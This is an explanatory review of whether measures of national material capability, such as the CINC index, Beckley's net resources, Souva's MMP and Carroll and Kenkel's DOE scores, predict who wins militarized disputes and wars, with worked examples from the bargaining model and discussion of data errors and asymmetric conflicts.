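# Do measured capability ratios predict who wins crises and wars?

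## What is measured and what bargaining theory predicts

Since the 1960s, political scientists have tried to measure the strength of states and find out what those measurements predict. They usually score each state on its population, industry and armed forces, then check whether the higher-scoring of two states in conflict came out ahead. Anyone who expects a country with a lead in artificial intelligence to extract better terms from its rivals is assuming that stronger states get their way. Testing that assumption requires a measure of strength, a record of outcomes, and a theory of how strength should affect outcomes.

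### The index and the capability ratio

The political scientist Robert Dahl defined power as the ability of A to get B to do what B would otherwise not do. That is hard to observe because nobody sees what B would have done otherwise, so researchers have mostly counted resources instead. The measure they use most is the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC), from the Correlates of War project, a long-running academic effort to collect data on armed conflict. According to *The Balance of Power and War*, a chapter of an online course text, a Google Scholar search for "CINC score" returns about 1,200 hits for the years 2000 to 2025.

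The raw material is a table with one row for each state in each year. Correlates of War's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)* covers 1816 to 2022 and has six components: military expenditure, military personnel, iron and steel production, energy consumption, total population and urban population. The units do not add up with one another. As peacesciencer's *cow_nmc*, the documentation for a software package that handles these data, lists them, they include thousands of people, thousands of tons of steel and thousands of coal-ton equivalents of energy. The index gets around this in three steps:

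1. For a given year, add up each component over all the states in the world.
2. Divide each state's own figure by that total, which gives its world share of the component.
3. Average the state's six shares, with equal weight on each.

A hypothetical state might have 20% of the world's population, 16% of its urban population, 10% of its steel, 12% of its energy use, 24% of its soldiers and 8% of its military spending. The six shares sum to 90% and average 15%, so the state's CINC score is 0.15.

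Because the components are weighted equally, one of them can change the whole score substantially. In an early version of the data, a typing error gave Russia about 15.2 million military personnel in 2000 instead of about 1 million. When Correlates of War corrected that one entry, Russia's CINC score for the year fell from 0.11 to 0.05. The score also depends on which troops are counted and when. The project's definition of military personnel, which Our World in Data's *Military personnel* (2026) reproduces, includes active regular forces on 1 January and excludes reserves. Troops mobilized in the summer before a war are not counted unless they are still under arms the next January.

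To compare two states, which the literature calls a dyad, researchers compute a capability ratio by dividing one state's score by the sum of both. In the 2007 data, China scored 0.199 and the United States 0.142. The American ratio against China was 0.142 / (0.142 + 0.199), or about 0.42, and the Chinese ratio was 0.58. CINC therefore put China ahead in 2007, which hints at a problem with the index, since it counts population twice and leaves out technology.

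The form of the ratio varies from study to study. *The Balance of Power and War* takes the logarithm of one state's score over the other's. Maoz, Johnson and colleagues (2019), in *The Dyadic Militarized Interstate Disputes (MIDs) Dataset Version 3.0*, always put the larger score in the numerator, so their measure runs from 0.5 at parity towards 1 at extreme preponderance. This measure shows how lopsided a dyad is but not which state is stronger.

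### Three outcomes and the records of them

"Getting its way" can mean that a state wins a war, obtains a concession in a crisis, or is able to start a fight when it suits. A state can easily achieve one of these without another, as the Soviet Union did with Finland in 1939. Stalin wanted territory and bases that would shield Leningrad from a German attack. According to Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, the Finns refused, the Soviet Union invaded on 30 November, and after more than three months of fighting Finland gave up more land than Stalin had first asked for. Perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers died. Researchers who study war outcomes would record a win for the stronger side, while those who study threats would record a failure, because a threat is meant to get the concession without a war. Those who study the onset of conflict would record that the stronger state attacked.

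Sechser stresses that the outcome of a threat is distinct from the outcome of the whole crisis. By his definition, the American demand that Iraq leave Kuwait failed in 1991, even though American forces drove the Iraqis out after six weeks of combat.

Wars and crises are recorded in separate datasets. The standard list of wars also comes from Correlates of War, which defines an interstate war as sustained battle between the armed forces of two or more states with at least 1,000 battle-related deaths. A state counts as a participant if it lost 100 soldiers or committed 1,000 to the fighting. The list is suited to studying who wins wars, but it excludes crises that ended before the fighting reached the scale of a war.

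The much larger Militarized Interstate Dispute data reach further down. A militarized dispute is an episode in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another, by a deliberate and open act of its government. Coders start from single incidents and join them into one dispute if the participants, the place and at least one issue are the same and no more than six months separate them. Every war is also a dispute, but most disputes never come near war. The scheme has ten outcome codes. The ones that matter most here are:

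- victory for one side, when it prevails by force;
- yield, when one side gives in before force has settled the matter;
- compromise, when both give something up;
- stalemate, when nothing decisive changes.

Other codes cover the release of seized people or goods, unclear endings, and disputes that merged into a war. In their own analysis, Maoz and colleagues reduce all the codes to three results. A victory for A or a yield by B counts as a win for A, the reverse as a loss, and nearly everything else as a draw.

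These codes are less reliable than they look. About 85% of disputes have one state on each side and cause few problems. The rest have to be split into dyads, or pairs of opposing states, and many studies have used software to do it. For the Gulf War, this method lists Jordan as an initiator against the entire American-led coalition, although Jordan took no military action and was itself the target of threats. Maoz and colleagues went through the multi-state disputes by hand, and their outcome codes correlated at only 0.31 with those from one automated extraction and at 0.08 with those from another.

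The disagreement extends to the effect of strength. In the hand-coded data, a higher capability ratio raised the initiator's chance of winning rather than drawing (coefficient 0.98, standard error 0.19). In the two automated versions the coefficients were 0.36 and 0.12, and neither was statistically significant. The ratio did not affect the chance of losing rather than drawing in any of the three. Maoz and colleagues take this as support for studies that put resolve (a side's willingness to bear the costs of fighting for the issue at stake) ahead of material strength. That may be right, but if they used the ratio here as they define it, with the larger score as the numerator, the test shows what happens in lopsided dyads and gives little information about whether the initiator was the stronger or weaker side.

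Crisis data are a third kind of record. The main collection, from the International Crisis Behavior project, starts at the end of the First World War. It counts a state as being in a crisis when its decision makers see a threat to basic values, limited time to respond and a higher chance of military hostilities. Coders give each state a victory, a compromise, a stalemate or a defeat. A crisis can occur without any militarized act, and a minor naval incident may count as a militarized dispute without being a crisis.

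### The bargaining model of war

The standard account of why strength should matter to these outcomes comes from Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. Fearon points out that war wastes lives and money, so two states would both have done better to agree beforehand on whatever settlement they reach after fighting. A theory of war has to explain why they fail to do so.

Suppose states A and B dispute something worth 100, which they can divide in any proportion. If they fight, A wins with probability p, the winner takes everything, and both sides suffer losses from the fighting, whoever wins. Fearon calls war in this form a costly lottery.

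Let p be 0.6 and the cost of war 10 to each side. Fighting is worth 60 − 10 = 50 to A on average, so A will refuse any settlement that gives it less than 50. Fighting is worth 40 − 10 = 30 to B, so B will refuse any settlement that leaves it less than 30, which means A can get at most 70. Any split that gives A between 50 and 70 is better for both than war, and these splits make up the bargaining range. In general, the range runs from p − cA to p + cB, where the prize is set to 1 and cA and cB are the two sides' costs.

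If A grows stronger, so that p is 0.8, A's value for war rises to 70 and B's falls to 10. The bargaining range moves up to between 70 and 90, so the worst peaceful deal A would accept at 0.8 is as good as the best it could have gotten at 0.6. In the model, leverage means that the threat of fighting moves the terms, and moves them further when the side making the threat is more likely to win.

The value of a given gain in strength depends on the costs. The table below shows the example at two levels of cost.

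| Odds of victory for A | Cost to each side | Least A will accept | Most B will concede |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 10 | 50 | 70 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 70 | 90 |
| 0.6 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
| 0.8 | 20 | 60 | 100 |

At a cost of 20, the two ranges overlap between 60 and 80, so a state could grow considerably stronger and still get a worse settlement than before if it bargained badly the second time. The model alone does not determine where in the range the parties settle. In Sechser's version, one side makes a single take-it-or-leave-it demand, and if it knew the most the other side would concede, it would demand the top of the range. It usually has to guess, and a stronger state may risk a larger demand, which is one reason strength need not bring more successful threats.

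Fearon measures costs relative to the stakes, so a large advantage in capability may do little for a state in a quarrel over something minor. If p stays at 0.6 and each side's cost at 10, but the prize shrinks from 100 to 20, war is worth 12 − 10 = 2 to A and 8 − 10 = −2 to B. Both then prefer nearly any division of the prize to fighting, and A's greater strength guarantees it very little. Resolve also affects the outcome through these relative costs. If the prize is again 100 and p is 0.6, but A finds the war three times as painful as B does, with costs of 30 and 10, the bargaining range runs from 30 to 70. B can then hope to hold A to a deal that a more determined A would have rejected.

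The result assumes that there is a true p, that the leaders do not love gambling for its own sake, and that the prize is divisible. Fearon defends the last assumption by pointing to side-payments. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and President McKinley looked into buying Cuba in 1898 to avoid a war over it. Fearon concedes that some issues resist division in practice. The Franco-Prussian War grew out of a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne, and alternating kings was not an option. Powell (2006) later argued that even these cases are really commitment problems, in which the parties cannot trust each other to keep a deal.

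### What greater strength should and should not change

In the example, the bargaining range is 20 wide, the sum of the two costs, whether p is 0.6 or 0.8. If both sides know the odds and can keep their promises, they should settle both at parity and under heavy preponderance. So the basic model gives no reason to expect either fewer or more wars when one side is much stronger.

War happens only if something prevents a bargain, and disagreement about the odds can do that. If A puts its chance of winning at 0.8 while B puts A's chance at 0.5, A holds out for at least 70 and B will concede at most 60. No deal is acceptable to both once their estimates differ by more than the combined costs. Fearon argues that fully rational leaders could disagree like this only if they had private information, for instance about their war plans or how long their people would endure. He adds that they cannot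 simply tell each other the truth, because each side gains by seeming stronger or more determined than it is. His other main explanation is that states may be unable to commit to a bargain. A declining state may fight now because the rising one cannot credibly promise to honour today's deal once it is strong.

CINC captures little of the private information that spoils bargains. Steel output and population, two of its components, are public, so governments in a dispute can look them up as easily as a researcher can and should already have allowed for them in their demands and concessions. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, goes further, arguing that his conditions are necessary but not sufficient for war, and that explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a coin came up heads. On that view, a capability ratio might affect the terms that states live under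 but have almost no effect on which wars occur.

Greater strength should improve a state's terms, but better terms need not mean more recorded victories. Whether A can gain anything depends first on what it already holds. Suppose A holds 60 of the disputed 100 when p rises from 0.6 to 0.8. War is now worth 70 to A, so its threat to fight is credible and B should give up at least 10. If A had held 80 all along, fighting would leave it worse off, and its greater strength should get it nothing new. A dominant state that is content with what it has may therefore show no gains in the data for decades.

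Where A does have a claim, B may give way early. If B sees that the balance has shifted and hands over 15 without any threat, there is no militarized dispute to code, so the data miss some of the clearest effects of strength. When A does make a threat and B yields, coders record the same outcome whether B gave up a fishing ground or a province. Most of the data therefore give only a category of outcome, while the model predicts a share of the prize.

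The capability ratio and p, the probability of victory, are different quantities. An American ratio of 0.42 against China in 2007 did not mean that the United States had a 42% chance of winning a war with China. The odds of victory depend on the particular war, including where it is fought and with which allies, and averaging six world shares does not estimate those odds. CINC also omits some of the factors that Fearon lists as shaping them (strategy, tactics, the population's willingness to fight a long war, and the intentions of third states). *The Balance of Power and War* treats CINC and rival measures as proxies that are correlated with power but distinct from it. If a test finds no effect of the capability ratio, strength may not matter for that outcome, or it may matter a great deal and the proxy may be too crude to show it.

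## How often the indices pick the winner

The most direct test of an index is to count how often the higher-scoring state in a war won. In *The Power of Nations*, the political scientist Michael Beckley (2018) did this for 54 bilateral wars and for 276 bilateral disputes that ended decisively. He compared GDP, CINC and his own measure, net resources.

### Gross and net resources

Beckley objects that GDP and CINC are gross measures. A large population produces a lot and supplies a large army, but it also consumes most of what it produces, and many of the soldiers are needed to keep order at home. China lost the First Opium War to Britain in 1842 even though, by most estimates, it had the larger economy. Beckley argues that a contest with another state depends on the resources left after a government has paid for feeding, policing and protecting its people.

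Nobody has direct figures for those costs over two centuries, so Beckley approximates net resources by multiplying GDP by GDP per capita. He reasons that a state with high output per person has more to spare. The product equals GDP squared divided by population, so if two states have the same GDP and one has a tenth of the other's population, it scores ten times as high. *The Power of Nations Code* (2021), on the programming blog thirdwave, checked Beckley's replication files and found that the measure could be rebuilt exactly from GDP and population. To compare two sides, Beckley converts each measure into a fraction between 0 and 1, as in a capability ratio.

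The political scientists Anders, Fariss and Markowitz proposed another way to get from gross to net, called surplus domestic product. *The Balance of Power and War* explains it as GDP minus what the population needs for subsistence. This correction can give quite different answers from Beckley's, though the two ideas sound similar. The table below uses two invented pairs of states and sets subsistence at $1,000 per person per year. Each entry is the more populous state's ratio, so a value above 0.5 makes that state the favourite.

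| Pair | GDP | Surplus domestic product | Net resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 trillion and 1 billion people, against $8 trillion and 200 million | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| $1.2 trillion and 1 billion people, against $0.4 trillion and 100 million | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.47 |

Subtracting $1,000 a head for subsistence greatly changes comparisons between poor states but barely affects those between richer ones, because it is a small part of a richer state's output. Beckley's multiplication penalizes population at every level of income. The choice between the two methods matters a good deal for today's large powers, and the principle that costs should be deducted does not determine which one to use.

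### The scores, and how little separates them

Beckley's main rival in this kind of test is Mark Souva, who published an index of Material Military Power (MMP) in 2023. Souva objects that the usual measures capture latent power, the resources from which a state could build a military, and only indirectly the weapons it has. MMP combines a state's shares of the world's major naval, air and land weapons with its nuclear weapons and ballistic missiles. Souva tested it on 36 bilateral wars, then repeated the test on wars chosen by Beckley's method. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the higher-scoring side won.

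| Measure | Beckley, 54 wars | Beckley, 276 disputes | Souva, 36 wars | Souva, wars chosen Beckley's way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 68 | 64 | – | – |
| CINC | 70 | 64 | – | – |
| Net resources | 78 | 70 | 69 | 70 |
| Military spending | – | – | 75 | 70 |
| MMP | – | – | about 80 | 75 |

All of these indices pick the winner more often than a coin toss would, so the stronger side does tend to win wars, even when strength is measured badly. If chance alone decided wars, the state with the higher CINC score would win 38 or more of 54 only about once in 500 tries.

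Ranking the measures against each other is much harder. Net resources scored 78% and CINC 70%, a difference of about four wars out of 54. Their 95% confidence intervals mostly overlap, running from roughly 67% to 89% for net resources and from 58% to 83% for CINC.

Comparing the intervals is somewhat unfair to Beckley, because both measures were scored on the same wars. Only the wars in which they picked different winners can show which measure is better. The best case for net resources is that the two disagreed on four wars and net resources was right in all four. Even then, two equally good measures would produce a split that lopsided, in one direction or the other, one time in eight. If they disagreed on ten wars and net resources was right in seven, that chance rises to about one in three. A gap of four wars therefore cannot reach the usual 5% threshold, however many wars they disagreed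 on.

The evidence from disputes is better. The six-point gap between net resources and CINC amounts to about 17 of the 276 disputes. If the two measures picked different winners in fewer than about 60 disputes, chance would rarely produce a gap that large. But this calculation treats disputes as independent, and the same rivals appear repeatedly in the data, so a measure that happens to be right about one pair is counted as correct many times.

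GDP and CINC each predict the winner correctly in 64% of disputes. CINC's six components take great effort to collect, but they bring no visible improvement over GDP alone in this comparison.

Souva's numbers have the same weakness, and the sample is smaller. Across 36 wars, MMP correctly predicts the winner in two more wars than military spending does and four more than net resources does. The interval for MMP's rate of correct predictions runs from about 68% to 93%.

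It is more worrying that net resources did worse when another researcher tested it. Beckley reports 78% for wars, but Souva gets 70%, even when choosing wars Beckley's way. That eight-point drop is as large as the original gap between net resources and CINC. Part of the reason may be that MMP starts in 1865, so any comparison with it has to leave out earlier wars such as the Mexican-American War of 1846–48. Each author's index came first in his own ranking, which is a reason to put little weight on the order, though it is not suspicious in itself. Souva deserves credit for reporting results for both selections of wars, since the second narrows his index's lead over both military spending and net resources to about five points.

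The highest score an index could reach is also unknown. The counting rule treats a war between near-equals the same as a war between a very strong state and a very weak one. Suppose an index measured the chance of victory perfectly, and the favourite's chance averaged 75% across the wars that states chose to fight. The favourite would then win about 75% of them, and no better measure of strength could raise the figure. A score between 70% and 80% could mean that the indices are crude or that they are already close to the limit, and the count of wins does not show which.

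The indices seem to leave a lot out. *The Balance of Power and War* reproduces a list of nine components of national power by Hans Morgenthau, a founder of realist theory in international relations. The list includes geography, natural resources, industry, population and military preparedness, as well as less tangible components: national character, morale, and the quality of government and diplomacy. CINC covers industry, population and preparedness, and perhaps some resources. MMP covers part of preparedness. Neither measures morale or governance, for which no one publishes annual figures, or resolve, which many scholars regard as a rival explanation of who wins.

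### Better forecasts from the same data

Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, were much more critical of the capability ratio. They found it "barely better than random guessing" at predicting how militarized disputes end, and found that the problem was mostly the ratio itself and much less the data behind it. They built the Dispute Outcome Expectations (DOE) score from the same six components, and it predicted outcomes better by an order of magnitude.

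A DOE score gives the probabilities that a dispute between two particular states in a given year would end in a win for one side, a win for the other, or a stalemate. To produce the scores, Carroll and Kenkel trained several kinds of statistical model on past disputes and combined them into a weighted average. The models included a conventional regression and machine-learning methods such as random forests (which average the forecasts of many decision trees), nearest-neighbour methods (which look up the most similar past disputes) and neural networks.

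A flexible model can do very well on the disputes it was trained on by memorizing them, so the test has to use disputes it has not seen. Cross-validation arranges this in four steps:

1. Split the disputes at random into several groups.
2. Set one group aside and train the model on the rest.
3. Forecast the disputes in the group set aside, and score the forecasts against what happened.
4. Repeat until every group has had its turn, and average the scores.

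The weights in the final average come from the same procedure. A candidate gets a large weight if it helps forecast held-out disputes, and little or none if it only fits the disputes it was trained on.

Carroll and Kenkel scored the forecasts with log loss, in which the penalty for each dispute is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome. A probability of 0.7 brings a penalty of 0.36, a probability of 0.15 brings 1.90, and the penalty grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Confident forecasts therefore score well when they are right and very badly when they are wrong. The benchmark, which represents guessing, uses the average frequencies of the three outcomes as the forecast for every dispute, whichever two states are involved.

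The same six components do much better without the ratio because forming it discards information twice. Averaging the components with equal weight makes a state strong in steel and weak in soldiers look the same as its opposite. Dividing then hides how large the states are. A state with a CINC score of 0.20 facing one with 0.10 has a ratio of 0.67, and so does a state with 0.002 facing one with 0.001. The first two are great powers and the second two are minor states that may barely be able to reach each other, so their disputes need not end the same way. A flexible model that uses the components directly can treat the two pairs differently. It can also account for steel mattering more in 1910 than in 1990.

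An order of magnitude is a large gain, but from a very low starting point. If one proxy removes 1% of the loss and another removes 10%, the better one still leaves 90% in place. A lower loss also doesn't necessarily mean that a model is better at naming the winner. A model could lower its loss only by better predicting which disputes end in stalemate, which wouldn't help a government that wants to know whether it would win.

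The DOE score also has practical drawbacks. A capability ratio can be computed by hand, and it is easy to see what would raise it. The DOE score is a weighted average of random forests and neural networks with no such simple formula, so it is hard to say which resource a state could add to improve its expected outcome. The model was also trained on disputes that occurred, so applying it to pairs of states that have never had one assumes that their dispute would resemble those in the record.

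### How 70% right can be barely better than guessing

Beckley's finding that CINC predicts the winner in 64% of disputes is compatible with Carroll and Kenkel's conclusion about the capability ratio, though the two sound contradictory. A small calculation shows how both can be true.

Beckley counted only disputes that ended decisively. Most disputes end in stalemate, and the capability ratio does little to predict which ones will. Suppose 700 of 1,000 hypothetical disputes end in stalemate and the stronger side wins 64% of the other 300, or 192 disputes. By Beckley's rule, the ratio is right 64% of the time. But a forecaster who picked the stronger side to win all 1,000 disputes would be right only 19% of the time, while one who always predicted stalemate would be right 70% of the time.

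The contrast is even greater when measured by log loss. With the invented numbers, the benchmark gives each dispute a 0.70 chance of stalemate and each side a 0.15 chance of winning, for an average loss of 0.819. A forecaster who knows which side is stronger, and how often stronger sides win, can raise the stronger side's chance to 0.192 and lower the weaker side's to 0.108. This reduces the average loss to 0.807, an improvement of about 1.5%. The table repeats the calculation for the higher success rates that Beckley reports for net resources, with and without stalemates.

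| Stronger side's share of decisive outcomes | Reduction in loss, decisive disputes only | Reduction in loss, with 70% stalemates |
|---|---|---|
| 64% | 6% | 1.5% |
| 70% | 12% | 3% |
| 78% | 24% | 6% |

So a measure that correctly predicts the winner in nearly two-thirds of decisive disputes can still remove only a tiny fraction of the uncertainty about how a dispute will end. For a state certain that a dispute will be fought to a decision, the success rate among decisive cases is more relevant. For a state considering whether to start a dispute, the reduction in uncertainty across all disputes is more relevant, because the most common outcome is that nothing changes.

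A coin toss, which would be right 50% of the time, may also be too low a benchmark for Beckley's percentages. The analysis in thirdwave's rerun tests whether the initiator won, and states tend to start wars they expect to win. Always picking the initiator might therefore beat 50% without any index, and an index that made the same picks would get credit for information the initiator's government already had.

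### Errors in the ingredients

Some of the failure may come from the data used in the indices. CINC ranked China above the United States in 2007, mostly because of steel. China made more than a third of the world's steel that year and the United States about 7%. Since each component supplies a sixth of the score, steel accounted for almost 0.05 of China's 0.057 lead. The same index put the Soviet Union ahead of the United States for most of the 1970s and 1980s. In both cases the index measures volume regardless of quality, so a ton of basic steel counts as much as a ton of the finest alloy.

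Military spending ought to be the most informative component, but it is missing for about 14% of state-years between 1816 and 2001, far more than any other component. Leaders often have reasons to hide what they spend, and in a severe conflict the true figures may be unknown or lost in the fighting, so data are scarcest for the periods that matter most to a study of war outcomes.

How researchers handle a missing figure changes the score. The hypothetical state's six world shares average 15%, the lowest being its 8% of military spending. If that figure is missing and researchers average the other five, the state's CINC score rises from 0.15 to 0.164. If they enter a zero, it falls to 0.137. The usual remedy is interpolation, which draws a straight line between the nearest years with known figures. This works tolerably in quiet times, but a government that keeps spending flat for three years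 and then doubles it on the eve of a war will appear to have rearmed gradually, and researchers will misjudge its strength in the years between.

Because CINC uses world shares, the ratio between two states can also move when neither has changed. Suppose an index has only two components, steel and soldiers. State A has 20% of the world's steel and 10% of its soldiers, and state B has the reverse, so they are at parity. If other countries build enough mills to double world steel output, A's steel share falls to 10% and B's to 5%. A's score is then 0.10 and B's is 0.125, so A's ratio drops from 0.50 to 0.44, though A would be no worse off in a war with B. Adding new states to the data has a similar effect because it raises the world totals.

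The outcome data also contain errors. When software splits a coalition war into pairs of states, it records every member of the winning coalition as having defeated every member of the losing one. Morocco sent a small contingent to the American-led coalition in the Gulf War, so a dataset built this way shows Morocco defeating Iraq. Iraq was stronger by any index, so the case counts as an upset. The dataset also records a victory over Iraq for Kuwait, which Iraq had overrun in August 1990. A war that the stronger side won easily can thus add several cases in which the weaker side appears to have won.

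Beckley and Souva avoid this by including only bilateral wars. This excludes the two world wars, the Korean War and the Gulf War, and with them much of what a theory of power should explain. Their percentages apply to wars that third parties stayed out of, where an index of two states' own resources is most likely to predict the winner.

Random mistakes in coding the winner pull every measure's apparent accuracy towards 50% and shrink the gaps between measures. If coders record the wrong winner in 10% of cases at random, a measure that is right 80% of the time will appear to be right 74% of the time, and one that is right 70% of the time will appear to be right 66% of the time. The low agreement that Maoz and colleagues found between hand-coded and automated outcomes suggests that mistakes in the multi-state disputes are more frequent than 10% and less random. Coding mistakes probably explain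 some of the capability ratio's poor performance in large dispute datasets, but they cannot explain why DOE scores do so much better.

### Swapping one index for another

Most studies that use the capability ratio are about something else. For instance, a researcher testing whether democracies fight each other less includes the ratio as a control variable to avoid mistaking an effect of relative strength for an effect of democracy. If the ratio measures relative strength poorly, the study will still attribute some of the effect of strength to other variables.

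Beckley tested how much this matters by rerunning published studies with net resources in place of CINC. In most of them, the model fit the data better. Souva reports that MMP also performs well as a control. Carroll and Kenkel used DOE scores to rerun a study by Reed and colleagues (2008) on who starts conflicts, and their conclusion contradicted the original.

These exercises show that the choice of index can affect published results, so a finding that appears only with CINC should be treated as fragile. They are weaker evidence that the new index measures power better. Researchers usually compare models using a statistic such as the Akaike information criterion, which favours models that make the observed data more probable and penalizes each extra parameter. Replacing one index with another typically leaves the number of parameters unchanged, so any gain in probability favours the new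 index. Studies of conflict onset often have hundreds of thousands of rows, one for each pair of states in each year, and with that much data even a slight improvement in fit can look decisive.

The improvement may also come from something other than strength. Net resources includes GDP per capita, and rich states differ from poor ones in many ways that affect whether they fight. For example, they are more often democracies, trade more, and tend to have rich neighbours. An index that includes income will reflect some of these differences and improve the fit of a model of war onset, even if it predicts winners no better than CINC. The head-to-head counts of wars avoid this problem because they test only whether an index picks the winner, but they have at most 54 cases.

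## Why stronger states lose wars

In Beckley's and Souva's counts, the side that the indices rated stronger lost between a fifth and a third of wars. Luck and bad data must account for some of those defeats. Strategy, terrain, allies and political will may also affect who wins. Some researchers look for the effects of such factors by including them with capability in a statistical model of war outcomes. Others look only at wars between very unequal sides, where the stronger side's defeat is hardest to blame on a crude index.

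### Capability next to strategy, terrain and regime type

*Win, Lose, or Draw* (1996), by the political scientist Allan Stam, is an early statistical study of wars from the early 1800s to the late 1980s. It compares the resources leaders have with the choices they make during a war. Stam argues that domestic politics constrains those choices, so states often don't use their best strategy, and a strong state can waste its advantage as a result.

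*Democracy, War Initiation, and Victory* (Reiter and Stam 1998) presented the model at the centre of later debate, using data on interstate wars from 1816 to 1982. Reiter and Stam extended the work in a 2002 book. Each row of their data is one state in one war, coded as a win or a loss, excluding draws. They used a probit model, which adds up the weighted factors into a score and converts the score into a probability of winning. A score of 0 means a 50% chance of winning, and a score of 1 means 84%.

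In *Democracy and Victory*, Desch (2002) reran one version of the model on 197 rows and published the coefficients. The table converts some of them into chances of winning for a state that would otherwise have an even chance. Capability runs from 0 to 1, and the democracy score runs from −10 to 10.

| Change in one factor | Rise in score | New chance of victory |
|---|---|---|
| Own capability up by 0.1 | 0.37 | 65% |
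| Allies' capability up by 0.1 | 0.47 | 68% |
| State starts the war (democracy score of 0) | 0.91 | 82% |
| Initiator's democracy score up by 10 points | 0.68 | 75% |
| Target's democracy score up by 10 points | 0.64 | 74% |

Strength matters even after controlling for strategy, terrain and regime type. The coefficient on a state's own capability is about seven times its standard error. Each of the four indicators for the belligerents' strategies also changes the chance of victory by between 51 and 85 percentage points when the other factors are at their averages. Terrain has a large negative coefficient, but the model includes an interaction between terrain and strategy, so the effect of difficult ground depends on how the armies fight on it.

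The full model reduces log loss by about 52% relative to a forecast based only on how often states win, while knowing which side is stronger in a decisive dispute reduces it by 6% to 24%. This comparison favors the model because its 13 parameters were fitted to the same 197 rows it is scored on. A government deciding whether to fight also doesn't know for certain what strategy its opponent will use. Strategy itself depends partly on strength, since a weak state may turn to guerrilla warfare because it expects to lose a pitched battle. The model is therefore better at explaining past wars than at forecasting future ones.

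### The argument over democracy

Reiter and Stam focused mainly on regime type and found that democracies were more likely to win, both when they started a war and when they were attacked. One explanation is that voters punish leaders who lose wars, so democratic leaders start only wars they expect to win. Another is that democracies fight better.

Desch thinks strength and circumstance account for most of democracies' success in war. By his count, the more democratic side won 36 of 51 wars, or 71%. He then dropped wars that he considered unfair tests, such as those in which one side had an advantage of more than 2:1 on two of three measures of power. In the Pacific War of 1941–45, for example, Japan's opponents had 13 times its iron and steel production and 10 times its population, so they would probably have won even if they had not been democracies. The more democratic side won 12 of the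 21 wars that remained.

His statistical case is weaker. He points out that an initiator's democracy score has a marginal effect of only 0.027 on the chance of victory, against 1.48 for capability, which makes capability look 55 times as important. But the democracy figure is for one point on a 21-point scale, while the capability figure is for a move across its whole scale. Over their full ranges, democracy adds 1.35 to an initiator's probit score and capability adds 3.73, about three times as much.

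Dropping the unfair wars also leaves the estimated effect of democracy unchanged, with a coefficient of 0.036 in a model with no other variables. The coefficient stops being statistically significant because the sample falls from 197 rows to 34 and the standard error more than doubles. This leaves open whether democracy has an effect.

Desch's better objection is that the result depends heavily on a few countries. Britain, Israel and the United States account for about 56% of the cases of highly democratic states and 75% of those states' victories. Wealth, secure borders and strong allies may have helped these countries both stay democratic and win wars. If so, some of the apparent effect of democracy comes from advantages that the capability variable doesn't measure.

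Downes (2009), in *How Smart and Tough Are Democracies?*, objected to leaving out draws. Once he included them as an outcome, democratic initiators and targets were no longer significantly more likely to win. Downes also traced the decision to escalate the Vietnam War, one of the omitted draws, and found that senior officials in the Johnson administration expected a long and costly stalemate. Johnson went ahead partly because he feared that a withdrawal would cause a backlash and destroy his domestic programme. Reiter and Stam challenged the reanalysis later that year in *Correspondence* (Reiter, Stam and Downes 2009).

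Leaving out draws probably flatters capability as well, if the ratio is as poor at predicting stalemates in wars as it is in disputes.

### Lopsided wars since 1800

The other approach starts from wars that the stronger side should have won easily. In *How the Weak Win Wars*, Arreguín-Toft (2001) searched the Correlates of War list, including civil and colonial wars, for conflicts in which one side was at least ten times as powerful as the other. He measured power by multiplying a side's population by the size of its armed forces. He then halved the stronger side's figure, because strong states have commitments elsewhere, which made the cutoff 5:1.

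This threshold is easier to reach than it sounds because the measure multiplies population by soldiers. A state with 3.2 times as many people and 3.2 times as many soldiers as its opponent has ten times the power by this measure, but its share of the two sides' combined people and soldiers is only 0.76.

Arreguín-Toft later expanded the study into a book. The French Ministry of Defence's 2013 summary of the book, *How the Weak Win Wars. A theory of asymmetric conflict*, gives his count by half century.

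| Period | Conflicts | Stronger side won | Weaker side won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 34 | 88% | 12% |
| 1850–1899 | 78 | 80% | 20% |
| 1900–1949 | 43 | 65% | 35% |
| 1950–1999 | 43 | 49% | 51% |

Over the two centuries, the stronger side won about 71% of these conflicts. The side with the higher CINC score won 70% of Beckley's 54 wars, many of which were much more evenly matched. The stronger side should win more often when the gap is this large.

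Part of the explanation is how Arreguín-Toft coded outcomes. In the 2001 article he counted stalemates and unfinished conflicts as losses for the strong side, whereas Beckley counted only decisive endings. Vietnam, which Reiter and Stam left out as a draw, is a defeat for the stronger side under Arreguín-Toft's rule. Counting unfinished conflicts as losses also exaggerates the recent decline, because conflicts ongoing when the data end all fall in the last period. But it would take many unfinished wars to produce a drop of 39 percentage points, so some of the decline is probably real.

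### Stakes, strategy and war aims

The best-known explanation for such defeats is Andrew Mack's argument, in a 1975 article about Vietnam, that the two sides have unequal stakes. According to Mack, a weak state fights for its survival, while a strong state fighting a small and distant enemy does not. The strong state's public, or rival members of its elite, eventually tire of the war and force a withdrawal even if the army hasn't been beaten. In the bargaining model, the strong state's costs of fighting are high relative to the prize.

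Mack argues that the gap in power creates the gap in stakes. He can therefore say in advance which side will be more determined. If he instead inferred resolve from who held out longer, the theory would be impossible to refute. Arreguín-Toft objects that strong states often care intensely about small wars. Britain fought two small Boer republics from 1899 to 1902 because it believed that its hold on India depended on the sea route past the Cape. American leaders thought that losing Vietnam would make them lose their standing as leader of the free world.

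He also asks why strong states would have begun losing more often, given that the power gap was as wide in 1820 as in 1970. A defender of Mack could answer that the public had less say in 1820. *Democratic victory and war duration* (2025) offers some support for this, reporting that democracies appear less likely to win the longer a war lasts. But Mack's argument also covers authoritarian states, and it doesn't explain why some unequal wars end too soon for war-weariness to set in.

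Arreguín-Toft argues that the outcome depends on how the two sides' strategies interact. A direct strategy aims to destroy the enemy's forces, while an indirect one aims to break the enemy's will through guerrilla attacks on soldiers or through what he calls barbarism, the systematic violation of the laws of war, usually by attacking civilians. When both sides use the same approach, the weak side's strategy does not offset the strong side's advantage, so the strong side should win quickly. When the approaches differ, the war drags on and the weak side's chances improve.

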